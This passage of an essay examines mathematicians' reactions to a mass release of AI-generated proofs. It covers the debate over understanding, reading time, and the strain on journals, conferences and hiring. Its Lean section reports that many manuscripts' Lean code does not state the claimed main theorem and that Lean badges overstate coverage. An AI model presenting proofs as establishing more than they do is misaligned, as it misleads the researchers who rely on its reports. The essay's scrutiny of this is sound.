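By October 9, many people on social media were mocking the sentence "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done" in the AHM's statement. Aaronson reported the mockery on his blog and joined in, inviting readers to imagine the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy asking Srinivasa Ramanujan who had told him to prove all those bizarre identities. Ramanujan was a largely self-taught clerk in Madras who sent Hardy pages of unfamiliar formulas in 1913, and mathematicians still study his work.

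Posts like these are not a representative sample of opinion among mathematicians or anyone else. In the copy that Marcus reproduced, OpenAI's announcement on X had 33,300 likes, about one for every 460 views. Some people who commented under Tao's repost of the AHM's statement did so anonymously, so readers cannot tell whether they were mathematicians. The blog Proofs and Prompts collected signed reactions, but its hosts asked for the community's "gut feeling" and began publishing within two days. They also left out affiliations and career stages to emphasize that everyone was in this together, so readers cannot tell whether professors and doctoral students reacted differently.

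Marcus complained on October 7 that much of the discussion on social media had become an "ignorant cheering section" for the release, and that nobody was asking basic scientific questions. He posted this several hours before the AHM's statement reached Tao's blog, so he wasn't defending the association.

### Admiration and dismay

The best-known praise for the release came from Alex Kontorovich, who said that a human would have earned "an instant Fields Medal, no questions asked" for the 7/8 theorem, OpenAI's partial result on the Riemann hypothesis. Siobhan Roberts opened her New York Times report of October 8 with the remark, and The Straits Times also ran the report, under the title *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026).

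He was judging one theorem and did not address how OpenAI should have published it. Somebody could agree with him and still stop working with the company, but they would find it much harder to accept the AHM's flat denial that the release advances mathematics.

Tim Santens told Proofs and Prompts that he had considered such a result "complete science fiction". He thought that much could be said about the AI labs' behaviour, but that mathematical research would have to change enormously now that these models exist. Roman Sauer, who had found his own technique in two of OpenAI's solutions, warned colleagues that retreating to whatever qualities still look specifically human would leave them with an ever smaller role. He wanted a much broader idea of what a mathematician is and does. His view is nearly the opposite of the AHM's call to "return" to a science centred on human understanding.

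Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about the risks of AI, recalls in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (2026) that he declared October 6 "arguably the most earth-shattering event in the entire history of mathematics". By November 22 he thought the full Riemann proof might deserve that description instead. His claim that each manuscript in the release solves a well-known and important open problem is too generous, because many of the manuscripts overlap and some solve only special cases.

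Some of the people who were impressed were also upset. Xiaolei Wu was at the end of a national holiday in China when friends and colleagues began sending him the list of solved problems. It seemed to include almost every major open problem in group theory, his field. He had expected this to happen about a year later. Some people were still insisting online that the problems solved in their own fields weren't so important, but Wu felt he was already past that stage. Nicholas Williams wrote that mathematicians don't only solve problems but also decide what the good conjectures should be. He still found it sad that the ability to solve problems no longer set mathematicians apart.

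Aaronson's nine-year-old son taunted his mother, Dana Moshkovitz, because a robot had solved the problem she had worked on for her whole career. Aaronson thought she could at least feel vindicated, since she had never doubted the Unique Games Conjecture, though many of her colleagues had. Moshkovitz could imagine a "heavenly" future for people with creative ideas that AI could help them check. Omer Reingold, who is known for his work on computation with little memory, joked that he had said nothing when they came for Navier–Stokes, because he never worked on it, and only realized things were serious when they came for his own problem. The Navier–Stokes proof in September had directly affected a fairly small group of specialists, but the October release affected most areas of mathematics in one evening.

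### Did the AHM claim a veto?

The sentence about what mathematicians had asked for can mean either that OpenAI needed their permission or that OpenAI created work and trouble for people who had no say in the matter. Most of the people mocking the AHM assume that it wanted a veto, and their argument against a veto succeeds. Aaronson calls it a core principle that mathematical problems are there for "absolutely anyone (yes, even a hated corporation)" to try to solve. A rule requiring permission would have kept out Ramanujan and Aubrey de Grey, the amateur who made the 2018 advance on colouring the plane. Nobody could administer such a rule either, because no society or university owns an open problem.

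The AHM did not ask for a veto. It addresses its requests to mathematicians and the public, and nowhere asks OpenAI to withdraw a paper. Aaronson says he opposes the view that nobody should spoil mathematicians' fun by solving their open problems with AI. That can't be the AHM's position, because its compulsory commitments let members use a model to help find a proof. The AHM's statement comes closest to a veto where it endorses the advisory group's request that companies stop testing advanced problems on internal models. That request would restrict what a company does with its own computers, but only while other scientists cannot use the model.

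The AHM is partly responsible for the misunderstanding, because its statement didn't name any of the harms it was objecting to. Henry Wilton made the missing argument in his contribution to Proofs and Prompts. He described open problems as a resource that mathematicians had developed over decades or even centuries, and that was valuable because mathematicians valued it. Such problems provide long-term goals and a way to measure progress. For example, a supervisor may choose a thesis topic because it would be a step towards a famous conjecture, and a hiring committee that knows the conjecture can then see why the thesis matters. If a company settles the conjecture overnight, the supervisor and the committee can no longer use it to guide or judge research.

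Wilton cared a lot about at least thirteen of the problems on OpenAI's list, and expected checking and digesting the proofs to take months. He compared the release to a tsunami that mathematicians had had no time to prepare for. He also thought it was financially unjust that OpenAI's valuable models had learned to reason from papers that mathematicians made available for free.

His idea of a shared resource is helpful up to a point. People can accept that anyone may fish in a lake and still object when one boat takes most of the fish in a night. But a solved problem isn't used up like a fish, because everyone can use the theorem, and good theorems suggest new questions. Mathematicians may well replace the landmark problems they have lost, but that will take time, and a third-year doctoral student can't wait long.

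Mathematicians with permanent jobs and other interests can ignore OpenAI's papers, just as Hardy could have thrown Ramanujan's letter away. This is the obvious reply to Wilton, but it doesn't help a doctoral student whose thesis problem is on the list. The student must find out whether the manuscript is correct before deciding whether to continue. Hardy could also question Ramanujan, who came to Cambridge in 1914 and worked with him for years, although Ramanujan often had no proof to offer. Most of the October manuscripts had no human author to ask.

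Another reply is that human mathematicians deprive each other of goals in this way all the time. When Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s, anyone else who hoped to prove it lost that goal, and nobody thinks he wronged them. This seems right, and it means that OpenAI did nothing wrong merely by getting there first. The rest of the complaint is about the number of results, the lack of warning and the state of the papers. OpenAI could have solved just as many problems with less harm, for example by telling the affected fields in advance or making the papers readable first. The AHM had a reasonable grievance about all this, but expressed it in a sentence that sounds like a claim to own mathematics.

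Aaronson also argues that asking people not to solve problems with AI is unenforceable, because anyone with a GPT or Claude subscription will soon have these abilities. Events in November partly supported his argument, since the full Riemann proof came from Anthropic and restraint by OpenAI alone would not have protected the problem for long. But Alpöge used an unreleased model for it, as Häggström notes, so ordinary subscribers did not yet have the same abilities. The objection also applies less to the AHM's request that mathematicians stop helping OpenAI, because each mathematician can choose to comply without enforcement.

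### Is a true theorem valuable if nobody understands it?

Many people who welcomed the release thought that a true theorem is valuable no matter who or what finds it. Aaronson defended this view, though he knew of no direct practical use for any of the results. One manuscript, for example, gives a faster method for the Fourier transform, a calculation that splits a signal into its frequencies, and breaks a barrier that had stood since the 1960s. The running time falls from proportional to n log n to proportional to n(log n)^0.9999999999999, where the number of nines is approximate. With the exponent as written, that change in the formula alone would save about one part in three trillion for a billion data points.

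Aaronson thought that anyone who harps on this misunderstands mathematical progress. He had no doubt that if human mathematicians understood the new ideas in all 372 papers, they could do many new things with them, some of practical value. He saw this as another reason to keep human understanding at the centre of mathematics, unless people are happy to leave the understanding to AI as well. He and the AHM agree on this. Aaronson wants both to keep humans at the centre and to coexist with AI, and the AHM admits members who use AI in their research, although a headline on the Japanese site ビジネス+IT presented these aims as the two sides of the dispute.

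The AHM's denial that the release advances mathematics soon looked too sweeping, even by its own standard. By October 19, human experts had unpacked the proof of the 7/8 theorem, and one mathematician called its implications "staggering", according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). Experts had not unpacked other recent AI proofs in the same way, according to the article. A supporter of the AHM could fairly answer that one well-studied proof doesn't justify publishing hundreds of others before anyone understands them.

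In September, about three weeks before OpenAI's release, Timothy Nguyen and Timothy Gowers responded to the Fields medallists' declaration by writing about the importance of understanding. Their arguments also bear on the AHM's statement, which came later.

Nguyen, the Google DeepMind mathematician, posted his reply on X, and Proofs and Prompts republished it on September 18. He predicted that the medallists' objections "will not age well". He agreed that the true value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argued that mathematicians have repeatedly changed their idea of what understanding is, and even of what counts as a valid proof. They began with geometric constructions and later accepted symbolic calculation and proofs that rely on computers. The classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the building blocks of all finite groups, runs to thousands of pages that no individual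 can fully absorb. Nguyen saw AI as the next step in this history. He thought it might take many mathematicians to interpret what a machine had produced, and that this could be useful because they would have to decide what is worth understanding.

Nguyen also called understanding "in some sense, a luxury". In his view, people who believe mathematical truths exist whether or not anybody grasps them should welcome a machine that finds more of them. Navigators once needed great skill to work out their longitude, but now GPS does it for anyone, and nobody mourns the change. He thought that if famous problems turn out to be easy for a machine with enough computing power, mathematicians should regard this as a discovery.

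The comparison with GPS is convincing for people who only need an answer. A captain wants to know where the ship is, and a programmer may only need to know that an algorithm always works. But a number theorist usually wants to know why a theorem holds, and a verified proof that nobody can follow doesn't explain that. The classification of finite simple groups supports Nguyen's argument better, but specialists understood the separate parts of that proof and could answer questions about them. Nobody could yet do that for most of the manuscripts OpenAI published in October.

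Gowers published his post on September 17, and it also appeared on Tao's blog. He defended people who, like him, care most about solving problems, and told a story from his childhood. At about eleven he heard of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that two positive whole-number cubes never add up to another cube, and that the same is true of all higher powers. He tried to prove the case of cubes, and simplified it by asking whether the difference between neighbouring cubes could be a cube. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 have the differences 7, 19, 37 and 61. He couldn't see why such a difference could never be a cube, so he took the differences again and got a sequence like 12, 18, 24, which rises in equal steps. He then found that repeatedly taking differences of nth powers always leads to a constant, n!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n.

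Gowers never proved the theorem, but he learned a lot from trying. He didn't know that Leonhard Euler had proved the case of cubes more than 200 years earlier. Problems that OpenAI's model has solved can likewise still teach people who try them, which is some comfort after October. But such problems are easier to enjoy if you don't know they have been solved, and a curious eleven-year-old with a chatbot would find that out at once.

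### Jobs and status

Aaronson thought that people who object to AI solving open problems had given no reason why stopping would serve the public, as opposed to mathematicians' "narrow career interests". The economist Tyler Cowen had raised the matter of status more gently in September, again in response to the Fields medallists. In *The mathematicians rebel against AI* (Cowen, 2026), he rejected the most cynical interpretations of their declaration and admitted to a similar discomfort. He thought that fewer economists might soon carry the ideas of their discipline in their heads, because they could easily get the right answer from an AI. He found this disturbing, partly because so much of his own status depended on particular ways of thinking about economics.

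Cowen nevertheless expected AI to bring economics enormous benefits, most of which economists today cannot foresee. He borrowed a distinction between seen and unseen effects from Frédéric Bastiat, a nineteenth-century French economist who warned against judging a policy only by the effects that are visible. In mathematics, it is easy to see the student who has lost a thesis problem, but nobody can yet identify the engineer who will use one of the new theorems in 2040. This is a good argument against counting only the losses, but some losses are also hard to see, such as a talented teenager's future decision not to pursue a career in mathematics.

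Henry Bradford, another contributor to Proofs and Prompts, worried most about that teenager. He wrote that people need a great deal of time and effort before they can contribute anything meaningful to mathematics, and that bright young people may no longer have the incentive to put them in. He wanted mathematicians to agree on a realistic path by which a young scholar could become established. His concern is the best answer to the charge of narrow self-interest. If the public wants people who can understand, question and apply what AI systems prove, somebody has to train them, and they need some prospect of a job.

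The AHM is open about its interest in mathematicians' jobs. It announced in September that its main goal was to protect "mathematics and its practitioners", and one of its working groups deals with hiring. If universities came to prefer candidates who work without AI, members of the AI-free caucus would benefit. For now, though, the pledge mostly puts members at a disadvantage. They give up consulting work for AI companies, and those in the caucus also give up a tool that could help them publish more. People who cared only about their careers would probably take the consulting work and use AI.

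Aaronson is right, however, that the AHM should have given the public an argument. In its October statement, the AHM asserted that the norms of research keep mathematics in the public interest, but it didn't explain what people outside mathematics would lose if OpenAI broke them. In the same post, Aaronson also wanted researchers to hold the AI companies' "feet to the fire" over their conduct in mathematics and, more importantly, over the pace of AI progress and preventing a catastrophe.

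On November 3, Isabelle Gallagher, head of the French Mathematical Society, criticized mathematicians' pursuit of status in *Slow Maths* (Gallagher 2026). She wrote that the profession had made heroes of people for their technical skill and the number of papers they published in prestigious journals, and had given ever larger prizes to a few individuals and organizations. When a foundation offered money for solving a short list of famous problems, mathematicians looked on, "amused or even flattered". She said they blamed international competition and a lack of funds for a frantic race to publish, and did not stop to ask what their work was for. Doğan had made a similar point about publish-or-perish in September.

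She called AI the profession's doping problem. Researchers could get access to AI themselves, and some institutions provided it without limit. At first they used ChatGPT to check a bibliography or rephrase a paragraph. Later they could ask it to do a calculation, and eventually to work out which calculation to do.

The comparison with doping in cycling describes the pressure on individuals well. If some cyclists dope and the judges look only at the finishing order, the others must dope too or fall behind. Members of the AI-free caucus face much the same choice when committees count papers. But other mathematicians can use a correct theorem no matter how it was found, whereas a doped cyclist's time is of no use to anyone else.

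## Does a mass release of proofs advance mathematics or overwhelm it?

The AHM and the people who welcomed OpenAI's release could probably agree that a theorem becomes more useful once people understand its proof. They disagree about whether a proof that a computer has checked, but that nobody understands yet, is already progress. The disagreement hardly matters for a single important paper, which specialists will read soon, but it does matter when a company publishes 372 families of results in one evening, because some may go unread for years.

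In *Reading Messy Proofs*, Fortnow (2026) recalls spending many hours on a handwritten manuscript as a new graduate student in 1985, until he felt he had checked every step. His adviser cut short his presentation and asked for the intuition behind the proof, and Fortnow had nothing to say. A successful Lean check leaves mathematicians in much the same position, with a proof that has been checked but not understood, though none of them has had to read the steps.

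### Thurston's case for understanding

William Thurston, a geometer and Fields medallist, gave the best-known defence of the view that progress means human understanding in his 1993 paper *On proof and progress in mathematics*. He asks how mathematicians advance human understanding, because he thought that starting with how they prove theorems would assume that progress consists of proving them. He wrote that mathematicians are not trying to meet "some abstract production quota of definitions, theorems and proofs". His example is the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough for any map if neighbouring countries must differ. Its proof caused a controversy because it relied on a massive computer calculation. Thurston thought that few people doubted the theorem, and that critics of the proof were unhappy because they still wanted to understand why the theorem was true.

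Thurston's most relevant evidence comes from his own career. He started out studying foliations, which are, roughly, ways of filling a space with layers like the pages of a book. He quickly proved several dramatic theorems, and within a couple of years people began leaving the field. Colleagues told him, as a compliment, that he was killing the field, and others advised graduate students to work on something else. Thurston thought the field still had good questions. He blamed his papers, which were so hard to read that they discouraged newcomers, and his assumption that other people only wanted answers. They also wanted to understand the subject for themselves and needed credit for theorems of their own.

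He later proved another surprising theorem, about three-dimensional spaces, and this time he put far more effort into explaining it. He sent notes to a mailing list that grew to about 1,200 people, gave many talks and attended a summer workshop where specialists from several fields compared their ways of thinking. Understanding still came slowly. Readers told him that the notes were inspiring but that their seminar had needed three weeks to work out the details of one section.

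These are one man's memories of two fields, which may have differed in other ways. But both reasons he gives for the exodus from foliations were present in October. Most of the manuscripts were hard to read, and mathematicians could no longer earn credit for solving the problems.

*Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that people who quote Thurston often forget he was also defending himself. Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had used his work on three-dimensional spaces as an example of a grand insight published without a full proof. *Response to comments on “Theoretical mathematics”*, their reply to his essay, praised his vision but complained that he had steered the discussion away from honest advertising and from the goal of putting proofs in the written record. They thought his analysis might suit other sciences better, since they have weaker tools for making results reliable.

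The October release almost reverses that dispute. Thurston could explain his ideas in person, but his critics wanted more of the argument in writing. OpenAI published hundreds of written arguments, many of them checked by computer, but hardly anybody could explain them on the day of the release. The formalized manuscripts do well by Jaffe and Quinn's standard of rigor but badly by Thurston's standard of human understanding.

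### Using a theorem as a sealed box

Timothy Nguyen's point that mathematicians rely on theorems they don't fully understand applies even to specialists. Fortnow admits he gave up on fully understanding several central theorems of his own field, even after hearing their authors speak. He trusted the authors and hoped he could trust other readers too.

The Unique Games Conjecture is an example of a question whose answer can be useful immediately. Computer scientists had spent years proving theorems that assume the conjecture is true, such as a limit on how well efficient algorithms can approximate Max-Cut. A correct proof of the conjecture removes that assumption from all these theorems at once, whether or not anybody can follow the proof.

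This is a real advance, but a special case, because people already knew what they would do with the answer. Many open problems have no such known consequences, and mathematicians value them mainly for the methods a solution might require. For those problems, an unread proof contributes much less.

In September, before the release, the theoretical computer scientists Pravesh Kothari, Raghu Meka and Prasad Raghavendra proposed a way to use theorems that nobody has read. In a guest post in Aaronson's *Archive for the ‘Complexity’ Category* (2026), they suggest treating each AI theorem as a data point and looking for patterns across many of them. They imagine that somebody in 1965 had a machine that could tell, for any computational problem, whether an efficient method exists. They argue that people would still have asked why some problems are easy and others hard, and that the theory that grew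 out of that question would still be one of the field's great achievements.

They would create a separate conference track for short papers with new definitions, questions or explanatory theories. Submissions would include a Lean certificate in place of written proofs, and referees would ignore how hard the proofs were. If this worked, a large release would be an advantage, since patterns are easier to find in hundreds of theorems than in five, and reading 372 statements takes far less time than reading 372 proofs. The three authors admit that they have spent their careers mostly on solving problems and would have to improve at this kind of work.

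### How a large release could do harm

Any harm from the release would start with a difference in speed. OpenAI's model took about three hours of computing to produce an average result, but a specialist may need weeks to absorb one. Specialists therefore have to choose which results to study, and they will start with the famous ones and leave the others for later.

A doctoral student can lose a thesis problem to a result that nobody has read. If students then avoid the whole area, as they avoided foliations, fewer people will know enough to read the unread proofs.

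A mathematician who stays and reads the proofs gets little reward for it. Mathematicians have mostly rewarded the first person to prove a theorem, and have given much less credit to the person who makes the proof clear. In August, after people had begun announcing AI results in casual posts online, the mathematician David Bessis asked in The Washington Post's *This may be the first academic profession to see its work taken* what incentive anyone has "to sort out the mess". Several groups may also spend weeks on the same famous manuscript, with most of the credit going to whichever explains it first.

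Readers who get stuck on an October manuscript also have no human author to ask. Fortnow, who used to write to authors only as a last resort, thinks AI makes up for some of this because a reader can now ask a model about a difficult step. Melanie Matchett Wood, who helped write a human version of the unit-distance proof and later joined AGMAI, was less impressed. She told The Washington Post in August that the best models explain the easy parts of an argument at length and rush through the hard ones. Models have improved since then, but a reader who doesn't yet know which step is hard may not notice when an explanation skips it.

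Reading the proofs also takes time from other research. In its statement on the release, which Aaronson reproduces, AGMAI called publication the beginning of human understanding and warned that the future of research "cannot consist only of understanding results produced by AI labs". It wanted mathematicians to be able to ask their own questions, including in areas that no company has chosen for demonstrating a model's abilities.

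Daniel Litt's worst case is the extreme version of this, in which human expertise disappears, but he considers it unlikely. There is no evidence yet that students are leaving particular fields because of the October release. Two months is too soon to tell, since most students choose a subject once a year.

Companies can avoid some of these problems by having experts write up results before release. The day before OpenAI's release, Virginia Williams and Josh Alman posted faster methods for two classic problems. One of these, 3SUM, is to decide whether a list contains three numbers that add up to zero. An Anthropic model had supplied the crucial idea, and Anthropic paid the two computer scientists to write and announce a readable version. Readers got a clear paper and could question its two authors. But Anthropic also chose who got the job, which Aaronson sees as the weakness of this approach.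 The approach would also be slow for hundreds of results, because somebody would have to digest each one before anyone else could see it.

### How long it would take to read everything

If one expert needed 100 hours to absorb each result family, all 372 would take 37,200 hours, or about 22 years of work at 1,700 hours a year.

The best documented reading so far is Dana Moshkovitz's work on the Unique Games proof. By October 30 she had spent "essentially all of her time" on it for a few weeks, according to Aaronson, her husband. About three weeks passed between the release and the week of her first talks, which makes 120 hours at 40 hours a week. She studied the proof with Subhash Khot, who proposed the conjecture, and with Johan Håstad, Dor Minzer and other colleagues. If the four named experts each spent 120 hours, which is only a guess, the total was 480 hours.

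Thurston gives a much lower figure for ordinary papers. He thought members of a subfield could read and understand a 15- or 20-page paper in a few hours or perhaps days. The table uses two eight-hour days for each of the 722 manuscripts.

| Assumption | Total hours | Years of one person's work |
|---|---|---|
| 100 hours per family | 37,200 | 22 |
| 120 hours per family, as for Moshkovitz | 44,640 | 26 |
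| Four experts per family, 120 hours each | 178,560 | 105 |
| 16 hours per manuscript, based on Thurston | 11,552 | 7 |
| 100 hours per family, halved by AI explanations | 18,600 | 11 |

The true figure is hard to guess even from this range. Unique Games is one of the most important results in the release and perhaps harder than most, but Moshkovitz had worked on the problem since about 2009, and most readers would start out knowing less. Thurston was thinking of clearly written papers by humans, and some of OpenAI's manuscripts are much longer, including the 199-page one on the Riemann hypothesis. Nobody has measured how much time AI explanations save. Moshkovitz's 120 hours already include help from GPT-6 Astra, so it would be wrong to halve them again.

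The profession as a whole could read the October release if mathematicians divided the work. The total would still be 37,200 hours, but the wait would be much shorter. If a different expert took each of the 372 families, they could all finish in about three weeks of full-time work. Spread evenly over the 4,445 people who signed the Leiden Declaration, the total would come to little more than eight hours each.

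The work can't be spread evenly, however, because a specialist in fluids can do little with a proof about prime numbers. Suppose a small specialty has four experts and eight new families. Each expert must then find 200 hours, or about six weeks, on top of teaching and their other work. Each would learn only their own share and would still have to explain it to the other three.

The calculation also treats the release as a single event. If companies published this much every three months, keeping up would require about 88 people who did nothing but read. Results have kept coming so far. On October 26, Aaronson reported that an OpenAI model had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long computers must take to solve the logic problem 3SAT. He compared the results to an endless buffet, with people still struggling to digest the previous courses.

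### Strain on journals, conferences and hiring

The clearest numbers on overload concern AI-assisted papers in general, and most of them predate OpenAI's release. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that submissions to arXiv, the main website for preprints in mathematics, physics and computer science, rose from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The September 2026 submissions led to almost 9,000 support tickets for arXiv's staff and moderators. From October 1, five days before the release, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month. It called the limit a stopgap while it improves its moderation tools and works out what authors who use AI should reasonably be allowed to submit (Boboris, 2026).

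Submissions nevertheless reached a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). But October is a day longer than September, and the daily average rose by only about 1%, from 1,345 to 1,360. The limit may have slowed the growth, although one month is too little to be sure. OpenAI's 722 manuscripts did not cause the record, since the company published them on GitHub.

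Theoretical computer scientists saw a sharper rise. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), one of their leading conferences, received about 800 submissions in each of the previous two years. For 2027 its organizers feared 1,200 to 1,600, or many more if they did nothing, according to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*. They had seen submissions rise by 50% at one related conference and 66% at another. They adopted new rules, but STOC's list of submissions still has 1,665 papers. With 99 people on the programme committee and three readers per paper, each member would be responsible for about 50 papers.

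STOC's organizers worried about understanding as well as volume. AI had made it much easier to solve important open problems without knowing the area or why the problem mattered, and people who did so could not answer basic questions after a talk. STOC now limits each author to five submissions, makes the papers public and prints the authors' names. Authors and referees may both use AI. One author's name appears on five consecutive papers in the list, so the limit seems to matter to some authors.

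Each paper also needs a 20- to 30-minute video in which an author appears and explains the work, though authors may prepare the slides with AI. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow reviewers to reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits. This comes close to making Thurston's view a condition of publication, since a paper with a correct theorem can be rejected if its authors can't explain it.

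Fortnow (2026), in *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era*, thought the video would discourage people from generating papers with a few prompts. He also worried that it would hurt non-native English speakers, and that the limit of five might hurt students whose supervisors write many papers. He wrote on September 23, so the rules can't have been a reaction to the October release. A few authors may have built on OpenAI's results before the November 2 submission deadline, but the organizers had already expected most of the increase.

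Fortnow (2026), in *How Will We Judge?*, asks how hiring committees should judge a candidate's part in an AI-assisted paper, and whether they would simply be rewarding good prompts and access to expensive models. He thinks candidates will word their disclosures of AI use carefully, perhaps misleadingly, once committees start to rely on them. Recommendation letters help less than they did because many now seem to be AI-generated too. He endorses a statement in which a group of theory faculty ask committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works produced since July 2026, plus any number of earlier ones. The faculty also ask committees to test candidates' understanding more thoroughly, for example in a blackboard talk.

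The July date shows that this group, too, was reacting to AI papers in general. Some of the trouble predates these papers. Fortnow writes that students and young professors were already dividing their work into the smallest publishable pieces because committees count papers.

The mathematicians who met at Harvard in October wanted to change how committees evaluate research. Harvard CMSA recommends giving less weight to the first proof of a result, especially when anyone could easily get the argument from an AI tool. It wants committees to give credit for turning verified machine proofs into readable mathematics. It also asks them to value a person's independent proofs and partial progress even when an AI result overlaps with them, which would help a student whose thesis problem OpenAI had solved. Departments might even accept research statements that don't mention future plans. If universities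 followed this advice, a mathematician could reasonably spend a year reading the October manuscripts. But universities have not had time to adopt it, so a young mathematician who relies on it now takes a risk.

### What people have learned from the results so far

Several people began the work immediately. By the day after the release, Fortnow's reading list covered 103 families, with summaries, and marked the ones that had Lean proofs. A list like this saves other readers hours of searching, though it doesn't explain any of the proofs.

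Moshkovitz's progress is the best evidence that mathematicians can come to understand a bad paper. On the night of the release, she compared the Unique Games manuscript to something written on psychedelics. Before the end of October, she had given two whiteboard talks on it at the Simons Institute in Berkeley and announced a two-hour version for November 4 in Austin, to be broadcast live. Her abstract, which Aaronson posted, offers a "mental map" of the proof. The strange code at its centre now has a descriptive name, "Hadamard with a noise test". She also identifies ingredients that could be useful elsewhere, including a simple quadratic expression that behaves like a linear one. Thurston would have recognized all of this work, done in less than a month, as progress.

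This case is unusual because Moshkovitz was on sabbatical, had thought about the conjecture for some 17 years and could work with the person who proposed it. Few of the other families are sure to get as much expert attention. The other well-documented example, the 7/8 theorem on the Riemann hypothesis that number theorists had worked through by October 19, was also among the most famous results in the release.

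Work on OpenAI's earlier results suggests that mathematicians may be able to build on the new proofs. After the company announced its nonsofic group in August, Gábor Kun and Andreas Thom, whose papers the proof had combined, quickly wrote a paper that simplified and extended the argument. Thom told The Washington Post that the new concepts had emerged from "the engagement of humans with the proof". But OpenAI published only ten results that month, and Kun and Thom each already knew half of the argument.

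Fortnow expects people, perhaps working with AI, to find simpler and stronger versions of some of the October theorems. He points out that human proofs were often messy too, especially early versions, and sometimes became clear only much later. One of the theorems he had given up on, the PCP theorem, states roughly that a proof can be written so that a checker will probably catch any mistake by reading only a few randomly chosen places. Irit Dinur found a much better proof of it more than a decade after the first. Fortnow didn't really understand the 1985 manuscript until he and a colleague wrote a different proof years later. Gasarch also predicts that people will eventually read the October proofs, repair them where necessary and write enlightening versions, though he says each of these will take time.

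By this standard, two months of partial understanding is not a failure. But new results now arrive before people have finished studying the old ones. In November, the full proof of the Riemann hypothesis superseded the 7/8 theorem's statement about the zeta function, only weeks after experts had understood OpenAI's argument. If only results counted, much of their effort would have lost its value. On Thurston's view, they still have what they learned and can use it on other problems.

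## Are the released results correct and properly credited?

Mathematicians need some assurance that one of OpenAI's October manuscripts is correct before they spend weeks on it. A Lean proof can provide this, but someone still has to confirm that the theorem proved in Lean is the one the manuscript claims. Most of the manuscripts have no Lean proof, and few people have read these unverified ones closely. Lean doesn't check citations, so it can't help determine whether OpenAI gave proper credit.

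### What a Lean check establishes

In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post of November 12, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, explained how to judge a Lean proof. He wants readers to first ask whether the formal statement means the same as the theorem in the paper. His example is Fermat's Last Theorem, which concerns positive whole numbers. A careless two-line version in Lean refers to "natural numbers", which in Lean include zero. That version is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement, although it would reject any proof of it.

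A slip like this does little damage because it makes the theorem impossible to prove. Slips that make a theorem easier to prove are more dangerous. If somebody adds an assumption that the paper doesn't have, the proof may pass but establish less than the paper claims.

The other checks are more mechanical. The code has to compile, meaning Lean can process all of it without errors. It has to prove the stated theorem without a hidden change to a definition. It also must not exploit a bug in Lean's kernel, the core program that accepts or rejects each proof. Lean has had such a bug. Buzzard recommends the program Comparator for the last two checks (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). A proof that passes all of these checks is more reliable than an ordinary peer-reviewed paper.

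Buzzard wrote that for many of OpenAI's theorems, nobody had yet done all these checks. He had no reason to think any would fail.

People often get formal statements wrong. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), researchers wrote and reviewed Lean versions of 50 theorems from the Annals, a leading mathematics journal. AI audits then found mistakes in 11 of the Lean versions. In another seven cases, the audits found that the published paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false. Formal Conjectures, a Google DeepMind collection of 3,604 formal statements, had needed 511 corrections by October 2.

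The rate is probably lower for OpenAI's results because they come with proofs, and Lean would reject a proof of a false statement, whereas many of the statements in these collections had no proof when people wrote them. However, Lean would still accept a proof of a statement that is true but too weak.

*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that when an AI system translates a written proof into Lean, the two arguments may differ, as happened with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result in September. The theorem is still proved, since the Lean code is a complete argument in itself. But a mathematician who learns the method from the written version may be studying an argument that no computer has checked. The paper also proves that no procedure can translate faithfully in every case, though this result doesn't measure how often translations go wrong in practice.

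### How many results have a Lean proof

On October 10, Leech and colleagues reported complete Lean proofs for 42% of the release, or about 300 manuscripts. A month later, Buzzard said around 45% had "some Lean code", which would be about 325. The increase is weak evidence that OpenAI added many of the further formalizations it had promised, because "some Lean code" also covers incomplete formalizations.

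Both figures count manuscripts, and there seems to be no published count for all 372 result families, either for October 6 or for now. The best substitute is a survey of 38 families on prominent problems, *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026). Xie used AI to read each family, without compiling any of the code, and recorded its status as of October 11. Nineteen families had Lean code for the main result, and five others had it only for a secondary one. The survey describes the formal statement as faithful in 17 of the 19. The exceptions are the Riemann result, whose statement the survey did not inspect, and a family in which it inspected only part of the claim.

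By Buzzard's count, about 38 of 290 OpenAI theorems that come with Lean code have code that doesn't state the main theorem of the paper, let alone prove it. One manuscript is presented as a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. On Mastodon, theHigherGeometer wrote that the manuscript on the homotopy hypothesis, a problem in topology, probably has the same defect.

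OpenAI never claimed that every piece of Lean code covered a main theorem, and Buzzard has the impression that it published before some formalizations were finished. But by his count, only about 250 theorems have their main statement in Lean. If each belongs to a different manuscript, that is 35% of the release, and the figure of 300 formalized main results reported in October was too high. Readers have to open the Lean file to check whether a manuscript's main theorem is proved there, because a Lean badge doesn't guarantee it.

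### Errors and confirmations since October 6

OpenAI withdrew the three manuscripts affected by a sign error in less than 24 hours, Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported. The error invalidated an argument in one, and the other two relied on a related construction. None of the three had a Lean proof. The Chinese financial site 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026) adds that OpenAI attached an explanation of the gap to each withdrawn paper. The company also revised 14 others, but not all had faulty proofs. Some changes corrected a statement, clarified an assumption or updated a citation.

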